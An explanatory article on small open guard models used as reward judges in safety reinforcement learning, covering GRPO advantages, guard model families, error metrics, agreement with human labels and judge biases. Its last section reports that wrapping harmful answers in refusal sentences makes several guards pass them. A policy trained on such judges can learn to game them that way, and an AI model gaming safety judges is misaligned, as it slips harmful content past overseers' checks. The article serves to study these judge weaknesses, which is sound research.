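# Small open models as safety judges in reinforcement learning

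## What does it mean for a small open model to give the reward in safety training?

Safety training teaches a language model to decline dangerous requests without also declining harmless ones. Developers often use reinforcement learning for this. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the *reward*, and the model being trained is called the *policy*. This is different from a *safety policy*, which is the set of written rules about what a model may write.

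A training run can produce tens of thousands of answers, far more than people can score quickly or cheaply, so a second model, the *judge*, usually scores them. Many teams pick a judge that is small, with roughly 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and open, meaning that anyone can download its parameter values. The judge's scores are the update's only source of information about safety, so the policy learns whatever the judge rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake.

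### One training step

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their set-up is typical enough to serve as a detailed example. They used a pool of 12,000 prompts, 40% of which were harmful requests. At each step, the training program drew 32 prompts and the policy wrote eight answers, called *rollouts*, to each. Because sampling involves chance, the policy may flatly refuse a request in one rollout and comply in another.

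The judge reads a prompt and one answer, and returns the probability that the answer helps cause harm. The reward is one minus that probability, so an answer judged 90% likely to be harmful earns 0.1. On harmless prompts, the judge instead estimates whether the answer is a refusal, and a likely refusal earns little. After 256 verdicts, the program updates the policy and draws new prompts. Over 300 steps, this produces 300 × 32 × 8 = 76,800 rollouts, each needing at least one judge call. The main judge in these runs was Jev, a commercial model available only through its maker's interface. One set of runs used WildGuard, an open model, instead.

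The update rule was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a 7-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems. The older method, PPO, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and measures each answer against the other answers to the same prompt. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

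$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, and a negative one lowers it. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing any one token's probability.

Suppose the judge gives 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and it accepts one answer out of eight. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the accepted answer gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.47. If the judge accepts six, the mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation to 0.463, and each accepted answer gets about 0.54.

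| Answers accepted, out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven. The formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the full group size of eight, which would give 2.65 and 0.58 instead of 2.47 and 0.54. With either formula, nearly unanimous groups have a small standard deviation and so produce large advantages, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among GRPO's biases. A lone accepted answer gets more than four times the advantage of an answer accepted along with five others, whether or not the judge was right to accept it.

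When every answer in a group gets the same reward, each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the group gives no training signal. The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to avoid dividing by it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this lack of signal occurs however many of the answers were wrong. When Lee, Moon and colleagues turned their judge's probabilities into 0/1 rewards, 92% of the harmful-prompt groups on the Llama model gave no signal. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team dealt with the problem beforehand by sampling eight answers per prompt and discarding the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe.

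The objective has one more term, the KL penalty. Before training, the program saves a frozen copy of the policy. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from that copy's, and the program subtracts this distance, times a coefficient β, from the rest of the objective. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the distance for each token as *q* − log *q* − 1, where *q* is the frozen copy's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the two probabilities are equal, *q* is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the copy gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy now gives it 0.25, *q* is 2 and the estimate is about 0.31. PPO recipes usually subtract this penalty from the reward, but GRPO keeps it separate so that it does not affect the comparison within the group.

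The KL penalty is especially useful when the judge is fallible, because it is the only part of the objective that pulls the policy back towards its old behaviour regardless of the verdicts. Its weight, β, varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04, while the main runs with Jev used 0.001. *AgentMath* followed the earlier method DAPO and left the penalty out to encourage exploration. This is less risky in a mathematics run, which can check final answers against known solutions.

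### Kinds of judge, and how they came into use

Three kinds of model can supply the reward. A *reward model* learns from pairs of answers, each marked with the one a person or an AI preferred, to give the preferred answer a higher score. A *guard model* learns from labelled examples to classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, and is usually used to filter the inputs and outputs of a deployed chatbot. The third is a general-purpose model prompted with instructions for judging.

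A keyword list takes less compute than a small open model, but it makes a poor reward. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) compared a keyword reward with a judge model while training a 7-billion-parameter model to explain its own safety labels. The keyword reward rose to nearly 1.0 within the first six steps, although the explanations did not really match the labels. The judge model gave a stricter reward.

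AI feedback on safety was first used to train the reward model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote about ten principles in plain language and had a model choose between two answers according to one of the principles. They trained a reward model on these choices, mixed with human judgements of helpfulness, then trained the policy against that reward model. They used no human labels for harm and called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

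Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the method with human feedback. Human raters found 88% of the answers harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% before either. Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model, because a reward model learns from the answers of an early policy and becomes outdated as the policy changes. Instead, a general model rated every new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward was the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gave to each number and then rescaled. For example, if the model put half its probability on 8 and half on 9, the average was 8.5 before rescaling. To save compute, they used a small judge, the same size as the policy. People preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. They tested this direct version only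 on summaries and helpful dialogue, so the result is weak evidence about safety judging.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) applied direct judging to safety. The researchers broke a safety policy into yes/no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology", and a language model estimated the probability that each was true of an answer. The reward was a weighted sum of these probabilities and features built from them, added to the score from a helpfulness reward model. Humans labelled 518 answers in total, which the researchers used to tune the judge's prompts. In a human evaluation, 97.3% of the resulting model's answers were free of disallowed content, and it answered 97.0% of the requests it should have answered. For a model trained on human safety labels, the figures were 100% and 84.7%, so it was safer but wrongly refused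 far more requests.

That judge was a large model, comparable in size to GPT-4, and its mean accuracy on the yes/no statements was 93.6%. Three progressively smaller models scored 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8%. Those are general models that were given prompts but no training for the task. Makers of guard models try to close the accuracy gap by training a small model only on safety labels.

Since then, developers have used several approaches. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AI labels as currently used both to train reward models and to optimise the policy directly. The Qwen team trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model with a guard model of the same size as judge, once with the guard alone and once with an added reward model for helpfulness. Lee, Moon and colleagues used a judge's probability instead of a trained reward model. OpenAI has put much of its effort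 into a different approach. According to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company's main reasoning models learn its safety policies directly and reason about them before answering.

### The open models

*Llama Guard* (2023), from Meta, set the pattern for open guard models. The model reads a list of hazard categories along with the conversation and answers "safe" or "unsafe". *WildGuard* (2024) added a label for refusals, which is useful in training because a judge that checks only for harm will reward a model for refusing everything. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) covers four kinds of harm, and Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable safety policies differ. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) covers Llama Guard 3, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* covers Llama Guard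 4.

Several more of these models came out in 2026. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, gives reasons for its verdicts. Ollama, a site that offers models to run locally, lists version 4.1 of Granite Guardian. IBM presents Granite Guardian as a judge of whether text meets a given criterion, which can be one the user writes. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) and Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describe models that also accept custom safety policies.

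| Model | Released | Parameters (billions) | What it returns on an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1, 3 and 4 | 2023 to 2025 | 7; 1 and 8; 12 | safe or unsafe, with hazard category |
| WildGuard | June 2024 | 7 | harmful or not, refusal or not |
| ShieldGemma | July 2024 | 2, 9, 27 | risk under four kinds of harm |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6, 4, 8 | safe, controversial or unsafe; refusal or not |
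| gpt-oss-safeguard | October 2025 | 20, 120 | reasoning, then a verdict under a supplied safety policy |
| YuFeng-XGuard | January 2026 | 0.6, 8 | verdict with explanation |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | April 2026 | 8 | yes or no on a criterion, with optional reasoning |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | June 2026 | 4 | safe or unsafe, with optional reasoning |
| Shieldstral | August 2026 | 3 | probability of "yes" to one question |

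Both gpt-oss-safeguard models and the largest ShieldGemma are above the usual size range for a small judge. The new guard *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) checks only the user's prompt, so it can't judge which of eight answers is better.

### Why teams choose small open judges

The first reason to use a small open model is that training calls the judge many times. DeepInfra's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* page lists a hosted price of $0.18 per million tokens. If the prompt, hazard list and answer total 1,000 tokens, judging 76,800 rollouts costs about $14. Human labels are impractical at this volume; Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated that even labels from a large model were over ten times cheaper than human ones.

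Time probably matters more than money. In a step like the one above, the update cannot start until all 256 verdicts are ready. Shieldstral gives its verdict in a single pass through the network, whereas a judge that reasons first has to write out its reasoning for every answer. OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and use a lot of compute, and in its own products it first runs small classifiers to decide what the reasoning model should check.

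Closed judges can be cheap too. Judge calls to Jev, which is closed, cost between $1.60 and $2.20 a run. The advantage of open weights is control over where the judge runs. vLLM's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B* guide shows the 8-billion-parameter guard running on a single GPU, and Mistral says a 16-gigabyte GPU is enough for Shieldstral. A team can therefore run the judge alongside the policy and keep the harmful text generated during training on its own machines.

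A downloaded model's weights also stay the same, so a second team can repeat a run with exactly the same judge. A commercial judge can change between two runs, or during one. When Jev moved from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0, Lee, Moon and colleagues rescored 4,324 test items and found that the two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of them, depending on the dataset. The same rate of disagreement over 76,800 rollouts would change about 540 to 1,400 verdicts.

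Open weights also let a team inspect the judge to a limited extent. The team can read the probability behind a label, run the judge on thousands of known cases, or train it further, but may still not learn why the judge decided as it did. Only three of the guard models that *TRACE* (2026) evaluated produce explanations for their safety judgements.

### How to measure a judge's errors

Suppose people have labelled 100 answers, 20 as harmful and 80 as harmless. Judge A flags 16 answers as harmful, and 12 of them are. Judge B flags 60, including all 20 harmful ones. Judge C flags none.

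| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 60% | 80% |
| False-pass rate | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 50% | 0% |
| F1 (harmful) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.60 | 0.41 | undefined, usually set to 0 |

Accuracy is misleading here because it ranks the useless Judge C above Judge B. The *false-pass rate* is the share of harmful answers that the judge accepts. Judge A accepts 8 of the 20 harmful answers, so its false-pass rate is 40%. Many papers call this the false-positive rate because they treat acceptance as the positive outcome. For guard models, the positive outcome is often an unsafe verdict instead, so the "FP rate" on NVIDIA's model card is the share of *safe* inputs that the model calls unsafe.

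*F1* combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. It is twice their product divided by their sum. Judge A has a precision of 12/16 and a recall of 12/20, which gives an F1 of 0.67. F1 can be well below accuracy. On the answers in WildGuard's test set, NVIDIA's guard has an accuracy of 0.92 but an F1 of 0.77 for harmful content. F1 also does not show which kind of error a judge makes. In one test of newly added rules, YuFeng-XGuard had an F1 of 0.75, with a recall of 0.89 but a precision of only 0.65. Mu and colleagues use the name F1 for a different measure, the balance between a chat model's safety and its willingness to answer.

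*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance. Judge A agrees with the human labels on 88% of answers. Two labellers who flagged 16% and 20% of answers at random would agree on 0.16 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.80, or 70.4%. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, so Judge A's kappa is (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.59. Two human annotators who labelled 200 late rollouts for Lee, Moon and colleagues had a kappa of only 0.21, though their sample deliberately included disputed cases.

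The *Matthews correlation coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables, the judge's verdict and the truth. It ranges from −1 to 1 and uses all four counts, which for Judge A are 12 harmful answers flagged, 76 harmless answers passed, 4 false alarms and 8 false passes.

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{12 \times 76 - 4 \times 8}{\sqrt{16 \times 84 \times 20 \times 80}} \approx 0.60$$

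The denominator of the Matthews correlation contains the product of the numbers of answers flagged, passed, harmful and harmless. Kappa and the Matthews correlation are nearly equal for Judge A, which flags about as many answers as are harmful, but they differ for Judge B, which flags three times as many.

All of these need a yes-or-no verdict, but the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the judge's raw scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer gets a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ordering. If two harmful answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, then five of the six harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. *ShieldGemma* reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is related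 to the AUC but not interchangeable with it.

A high AUC can be misleading for a judge in GRPO, because test sets usually pool answers to many prompts, while GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt. A judge could get much of its score by distinguishing answers about explosives from answers about cooking, and still be unable to rank eight answers to the same question about explosives.

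## How well do small safety judges agree with people and with stronger judges?

Before any training, a team can test a judge on answers that people have already labelled. On such tests, the best small guard models agree with people on roughly nine answers in ten. A model that does well on one dataset can score far lower on another, partly because datasets define harm differently and some contain many more easy cases.

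### Size and family

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares how well ten guard models detect harmful answers. The table below gives their F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The English column averages seven datasets, and the Chinese column averages four. The last column gives scores on PolyGuard-Response, a dataset that covers 17 languages.

| Guard model | Parameters (billions) | English | Chinese | PolyGuard-Response |
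|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 | 82.0 | 84.9 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 | 83.7 | 87.3 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 83.9 | 87.1 | 77.6 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 79.9 | 61.5 | 63.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 | 74.0 | 62.5 | 74.0 |
| NemoGuard | 8 | 78.1 | 63.0 | 69.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 70.7 | 62.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 67.5 | 56.5 | 53.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 | 62.2 | 49.7 | 46.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 | 65.9 | 53.7 | 50.4 |

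Larger models do not always score higher. The smallest Qwen3Guard beats every guard from another family in all three columns, and Llama Guard 4 does worse than the smaller Llama Guard 3. Within Qwen3Guard, going from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters adds between 1.7 and 3.9 points. Going from 4 to 8 billion adds 0.2 points in English and slightly lowers the scores in the other two columns.

The Qwen team ran these tests on its own models, and some of the lead comes from the choice of data. One of the four Chinese datasets is an in-house set about politically sensitive topics, a category in Qwen's safety policy. WildGuard scores 17.7 on it and the largest Qwen3Guard scores 90.4. Without that dataset, the gap between their Chinese averages shrinks from 25.6 points to 9.9. WildGuard also scores much lower in Arabic (44.4) than in English (74.5) on PolyGuard-Response, so a judge's English score is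 a poor guide to how well it will judge a model that also trains on Arabic prompts.

### The "Controversial" label and differing safety policies

In Qwen3Guard's training data, the middle label, "Controversial", marks examples on which a strict and a lenient model disagreed. The Qwen team split the data in half and trained one strict and one lenient model on each half by changing the balance of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on. The label therefore covers content near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a change in the training mix can reverse the verdict.

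The Controversial label counts as unsafe in *strict mode* and safe in *loose mode*. The model's output is the same in both modes, but its score can change a lot. On the prompts in Aegis, a dataset with a strict safety policy, the 8-billion-parameter guard has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which is more permissive, it does better in loose mode, scoring 81.3 compared with 68.8 in strict mode. A guard with only two labels has to use the same boundary between safe and unsafe for both datasets, so it will look inaccurate on at least one of them.

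The effect is smaller for answers, which are what a judge scores during training. The largest difference between modes for the same guard is on SafeRLHF, where it scores 70.5 in strict mode and 64.2 in loose mode. The Qwen team suggests that datasets differ more about prompts because some allow borderline prompts, assuming the chatbot will answer them safely, while others block them.

The published averages use whichever mode does better on each dataset, an advantage the other guards do not have. This hardly matters for answers, where using strict mode throughout lowers the 8-billion-parameter guard's English average from 83.9 to 83.6, level with the 4-billion-parameter one. For prompts, the same change lowers its average from 90.0 to 86.2, below PolyGuard-Qwen's 87.0.

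Anyone who uses Qwen3Guard in training has to choose a mode, which determines whether answers it labels Controversial count as safe or unsafe. The Qwen team counted them as failures in its safety-only reward. Lee and colleagues used the guard as a *reference judge*, which measures results but never gives the reward, and counted Controversial answers as safe to measure only clear harm.

Individual labels show the same problem. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a judging system in which several models debate whether an answer violates a written safety policy, and examines cases where the system disagreed with a dataset's human labels. In one, a chatbot explained how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. The dataset labels the answer safe. The paper calls that a labelling mistake because the safety policy it uses, from the industry consortium MLCommons, forbids false information presented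 as fact. But the label could also be right under a policy that does not cover bad medical advice.

A team can put its own safety policy in the judge's instructions, but the evidence on whether judges follow it is mixed. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general and safety-specific judges, mainly on user prompts. When the supplied definition of safety differed from what the judges had learned in training, they mostly kept to what they had learned. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) found that the policy had much more effect on four inexpensive commercial models that reviewed records of AI agents' actions. Replacing a strict safety policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction. Half of the items sampled from the second study's main benchmark were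 deliberately ambiguous, which makes verdicts easier to change. It may also be easier for a judge to loosen a familiar rule than to apply one that contradicts its training.

### Small judges against human labels

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open judges on 100 answers, half of them labelled harmful by a majority of three annotators. The judges were WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and a 13-billion-parameter classifier released with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing chatbots. WildGuard agreed with the labels on 93 answers and Llama Guard 3 on 92. ShieldGemma judged half of the harmful answers safe.

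*CourtGuard* used harder material, human-verified answers from nine styles of *jailbreak* (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training). WildGuard did nearly as well as before, but Llama Guard 3 fell to 64.1% accuracy. ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version caught only 3.5% of the harmful answers. This may be partly because it covers four kinds of harm, fewer than the MLCommons policy on which the labels were based.

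*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares guard models with general models that have only been prompted to judge, using 596 answers labelled by majority vote of three annotators. The table gives the results of all three studies in percent. The false-alarm rates for Gao's judges are calculated here from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Study | Judge (billions of parameters) | Accuracy | False-pass rate | False-alarm rate |
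|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiras and colleagues | WildGuard (7) | 93 | 2 | 12 |
| | Llama Guard 3 (8) | 92 | 4 | 12 |
| | HarmBench classifier (13) | 83 | 12 | 22 |
| | ShieldGemma (9) | 70 | 50 | 10 |
| *CourtGuard* | WildGuard (7) | 88.5 | 5.8 | 15.4 |
| | Llama Guard 4 (12) | 81.5 | 21.2 | 16.6 |
| | Llama Guard 3 (8) | 64.1 | 33.6 | 37.4 |
| | ShieldGemma (9) | 52.5 | 96.5 | 14.1 |
| Gao | HarmBench classifier (13) | 90.1 | 2.6 | 16.0 |
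| | Phi-3.5-mini, general (3.8) | 77.2 | 35.2 | 12.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, general (7) | 62.1 | 82.6 | 0.9 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B, general (3) | 57.1 | 94.1 | 0.6 |

The general models rarely flag harmless answers, but they miss many harmful ones. Of Gao's 596 answers, 270 were harmful, so a judge that never flagged anything would be right 54.7% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B is barely more accurate than that. Gao did not tune the instructions, and better instructions might have improved the models' accuracy.

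A general model's agreement with people can depend a good deal on the judging procedure. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran five published procedures on the same 27-billion-parameter model and compared the verdicts with human labels on 400 answers. A procedure that asks for one overall verdict had an F1 of 81.2. Another, which splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores each, had an F1 of 92.5 but takes more computation per verdict.

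WildGuard has been checked against human judgments more often than most guards because researchers often use it to score their experiments. It agreed with people on 91.7% of 120 answers in *Mood Matters* (2026), 94% of 200 in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) and 97.2% of 540 in *AttentionSwitch* (2026). The 97.2% figure comes from a sample in which two-thirds of the answers were to harmless prompts, including some that models tend to refuse by mistake. For answers to harmless prompts, the main question is whether the model refused, which is easier to judge than whether an answer is harmful.

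*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results. It compared four open judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, with 6,642 human labels. On a balanced subset of 2,746 jailbreak answers, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, which scored 83% to 90% in the tests by Eiras, Gao and Mu, was right on 45% of one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's. Changing the decision threshold would not have helped much. JailJudge, another of the four, had an AUC of 0.48 to 0.64 on one model's answers, depending on the jailbreak method.

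The way answers were selected explains much of the difference. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which are common in ordinary test sets and easy for judges to get right. The remaining answers were a mix of harmful ones and ones that had been wrongly flagged. The figures show how much a judge's score can depend on easy cases, but they don't measure typical accuracy.

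### Agreement with stronger judges

Teams often check a small judge against a larger one to reduce the need for human labels. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) shows that high overall agreement in such a check can hide a small judge's failure to recognize compliance. Eight general-purpose models sorted the same answers to jailbreak prompts into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish, and their labels were compared with those of a commercial Gemini model. On one set of 900 answers, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with Gemini 78% of the time. Gemini labelled 128 answers as compliance, but Llama labelled none that way. It labelled 96 of those 128 as evasions and the other 32 as refusals.

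Agreement reached 78% because Gemini classed 644 of the 900 answers as refusals, and Llama usually recognised those. Another general model, with 8 billion parameters, kept 42 of the 128, and one with 9 billion kept 5. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before it answers, kept 119. Counting how often a judge uses each label exposes this kind of failure without human labels. Gao's results suggest that small guard models trained for safety, which Bin Safi did not test, would miss less.

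The stronger judge, Gemini, can also be wrong. When volunteers labelled a sample from the same set, the weighted results implied that 28.2% of the answers complied, whereas Gemini's labels for that sample implied 14.9%. A small judge that matched Gemini perfectly would have been just as lenient.

Small judges also disagree a lot among themselves:

- In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots that look up documents before answering, Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66. The other pairs of safety judges had 0.47 and 0.48.
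- In *MultiBreak* (2026), a set of multi-turn jailbreaks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b differed by about 30% in how often they judged the attacks successful. This was on two of the models under attack.
- In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three general models with 4, 8 and 27 billion parameters agreed pairwise on only 36% to 53% of labels. Their fifteen benchmarks included general knowledge as well as safety.

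Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous on several kinds of request but consistently differed from the human labels. Lee and colleagues similarly found that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each missed about half of the harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed.

### How far people agree with one another

A judge's measured accuracy depends on the quality of the labels. For *WildGuard*, three people labelled each of 1,725 prompts and answers. Their Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators, was 0.50 on whether an answer was harmful and 0.72 on whether it was a refusal. The majority labels became the WildGuardTest dataset, and no guard in the Qwen team's comparison has an F1 above 79.5 on its answers. Disagreement among annotators probably explains some of the gap between that score and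 a perfect one.

People agree more when the question is narrower. For *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, two annotators decided only whether each answer refused a harmful request or gave any usable help with it. They agreed on 95% of 200 answers, with a kappa of 0.89. WildGuard's kappa with the final labels was 0.86, so it agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other. In Bin Safi's study, annotators chose from six categories, and pairs of them had kappas of 0.80 and 0.70 on about 40 answers each.

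Annotators can also differ in how readily they label something harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 prompt-and-answer pairs. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, so they must have disagreed on at least 58 pairs, or 5.5%. A judge that copied the first person exactly would have an accuracy of at most 94.5% when tested against the second, and at least 58 of the 161 pairs it flagged (36%) would be false alarms.

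Disagreement between people limits what a judge's agreement with them can show. If two careful people agree 95% of the time, a test on their labels cannot distinguish a judge with 95% agreement from one with better judgement than either of them. The problem is likely to be worse for borderline answers, such as the disputed late rollouts that Lee and colleagues' annotators labelled.

### Why one agreement figure can mislead

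Like F1, an agreement rate doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, against human labels on 200 answers. The model agreed with the labels on 93% of them, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful answers it had called safe. Lee and colleagues found the same one-sidedness in Jev's confident errors.

For example, two judges might each score 1,000 answers, of which 500 are harmful. The lenient judge passes 100 of the harmful answers and makes no other mistakes. The strict judge rejects all the harmful answers and 100 harmless ones.

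| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| F1 (harmful) | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| False-pass rate | 20% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 20% |

The two judges would train a policy differently, even though three of the summary measures are identical and F1 barely differs. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a harmful request: a refusal, six harmful answers that the lenient judge flags, and one that it misses. With 0/1 rewards, GRPO gives the refusal and the missed harmful answer the same advantage, 1.62, so the update reinforces both.

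The strict judge would not make that mistake, but it can discourage useful answers. Suppose the policy refuses a harmless medical question seven times and answers it properly once, and the judge wrongly flags the answer. If the reward depends only on the harm verdict, the answer gets an advantage of −2.47 and each refusal gets 0.35. Which judge is better depends on the rest of the reward. A penalty for refusing could offset some of the strict judge's false alarms, but it would not offset the lenient judge's acceptance of harmful answers.

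Training also changes the answers being judged. Suppose the policy at first produces the same mix, 500 harmful answers in every 1,000, and the lenient judge catches 400 of them. In the extreme case, training replaces all 400 with refusals and leaves the other 100 unchanged. The judge still makes 100 errors per 1,000 answers, so its accuracy is still 90%, but its false-pass rate has risen from 20% to 100% because it passes every harmful answer that remains.

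The original test would not have predicted this, because four-fifths of its harmful answers were of a kind the policy no longer produces. Actual training is more complicated, because an update that discourages one harmful answer usually affects similar ones too, including some the judge missed.

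## What besides actual harm changes a small judge's verdict?

A judge's verdicts can match people's for the wrong reason. If most of the safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will score well on it. Researchers find out what affects a judge's verdict by keeping the answer the same and changing something else, such as the sentence before it or the wording of the safety policy. If the change doesn't affect whether the answer is harmful, a flipped verdict is an error.

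### Refusal phrases

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the data that guard models learn from. WildGuardMix, the training set behind WildGuard, has 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. All 10,651 refusals are labelled "unharmful", while 78% of the 10,635 answers that comply are labelled harmful. The training set for GuardReasoner, a family of guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, is nearly as lopsided, with only 114 of its 19,750 refusals labelled harmful. This is probably because developers get the safe answers, which are mostly refusals, from models with safety training and the harmful ones from models without it.

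A guard can fit this data well by learning that a refusal phrase means "safe", because almost no example contradicts that rule. The rule gives the wrong label when an answer contains both a refusal and harmful instructions.

Feng and colleagues tested whether an opening refusal changes a guard's verdict by adding one sentence to the start of each harmful answer in WildGuardTest. They tried three refusal sentences and three control sentences, one of which was an unrelated fact. For each set of three, they measured the *detection failure rate*, the share of all harmful answers that a guard flags at first but passes with at least one of the sentences added. If a guard flags 70 of 100 harmful answers but passes 20 of those when a refusal sentence is added, its rate is 20%. The rate can't exceed the share flagged at first, so a guard that misses many harmful answers can still have a low rate.

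The table gives the results in percent. The last column shows the refusal-phrase rate after a repair described below.

| Guard (billions of parameters) | Flagged at first | Lost to refusal phrases | Lost to control phrases | Lost to refusal phrases after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7) | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| GuardReasoner (1) | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| GuardReasoner (8) | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
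| Llama Guard 3 (1) | 64.2 | 18.1 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 62.4 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6) | 76.6 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8) | 81.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (8) | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 | not repaired |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (4) | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 | not repaired |

WildGuard lost more than half of the harmful answers it had caught. The larger Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard models lost only about two points more when the added sentence was a refusal than when it was a control, so much of their loss on this test came from sensitivity to any added sentence. They did worse in other tests. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 lost 23.9% on a second dataset, Aegis2 Test, when the refusal came at the end of the answer. The 1-billion version lost 39.1%, about four-fifths of what it had caught, and WildGuard lost 59.4%.

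The effect grows as the refusal becomes more complete. For WildGuard, a fragment with no refusal in it flipped no verdicts, a bare statement of inability flipped 4.6%, and a full sentence of refusal flipped 21.4%. Adding an apology before the full sentence raised that to 37.7%. So WildGuard is not just reacting to one or two keywords.

Smaller guards are generally more vulnerable. Three of the families come in two sizes. The smaller version did worse in 16 of 18 comparisons across two datasets and three positions in the answer. The average gap was 6.3 points for GuardReasoner, 7.0 for Qwen3Guard and 7.5 for Llama Guard 3.

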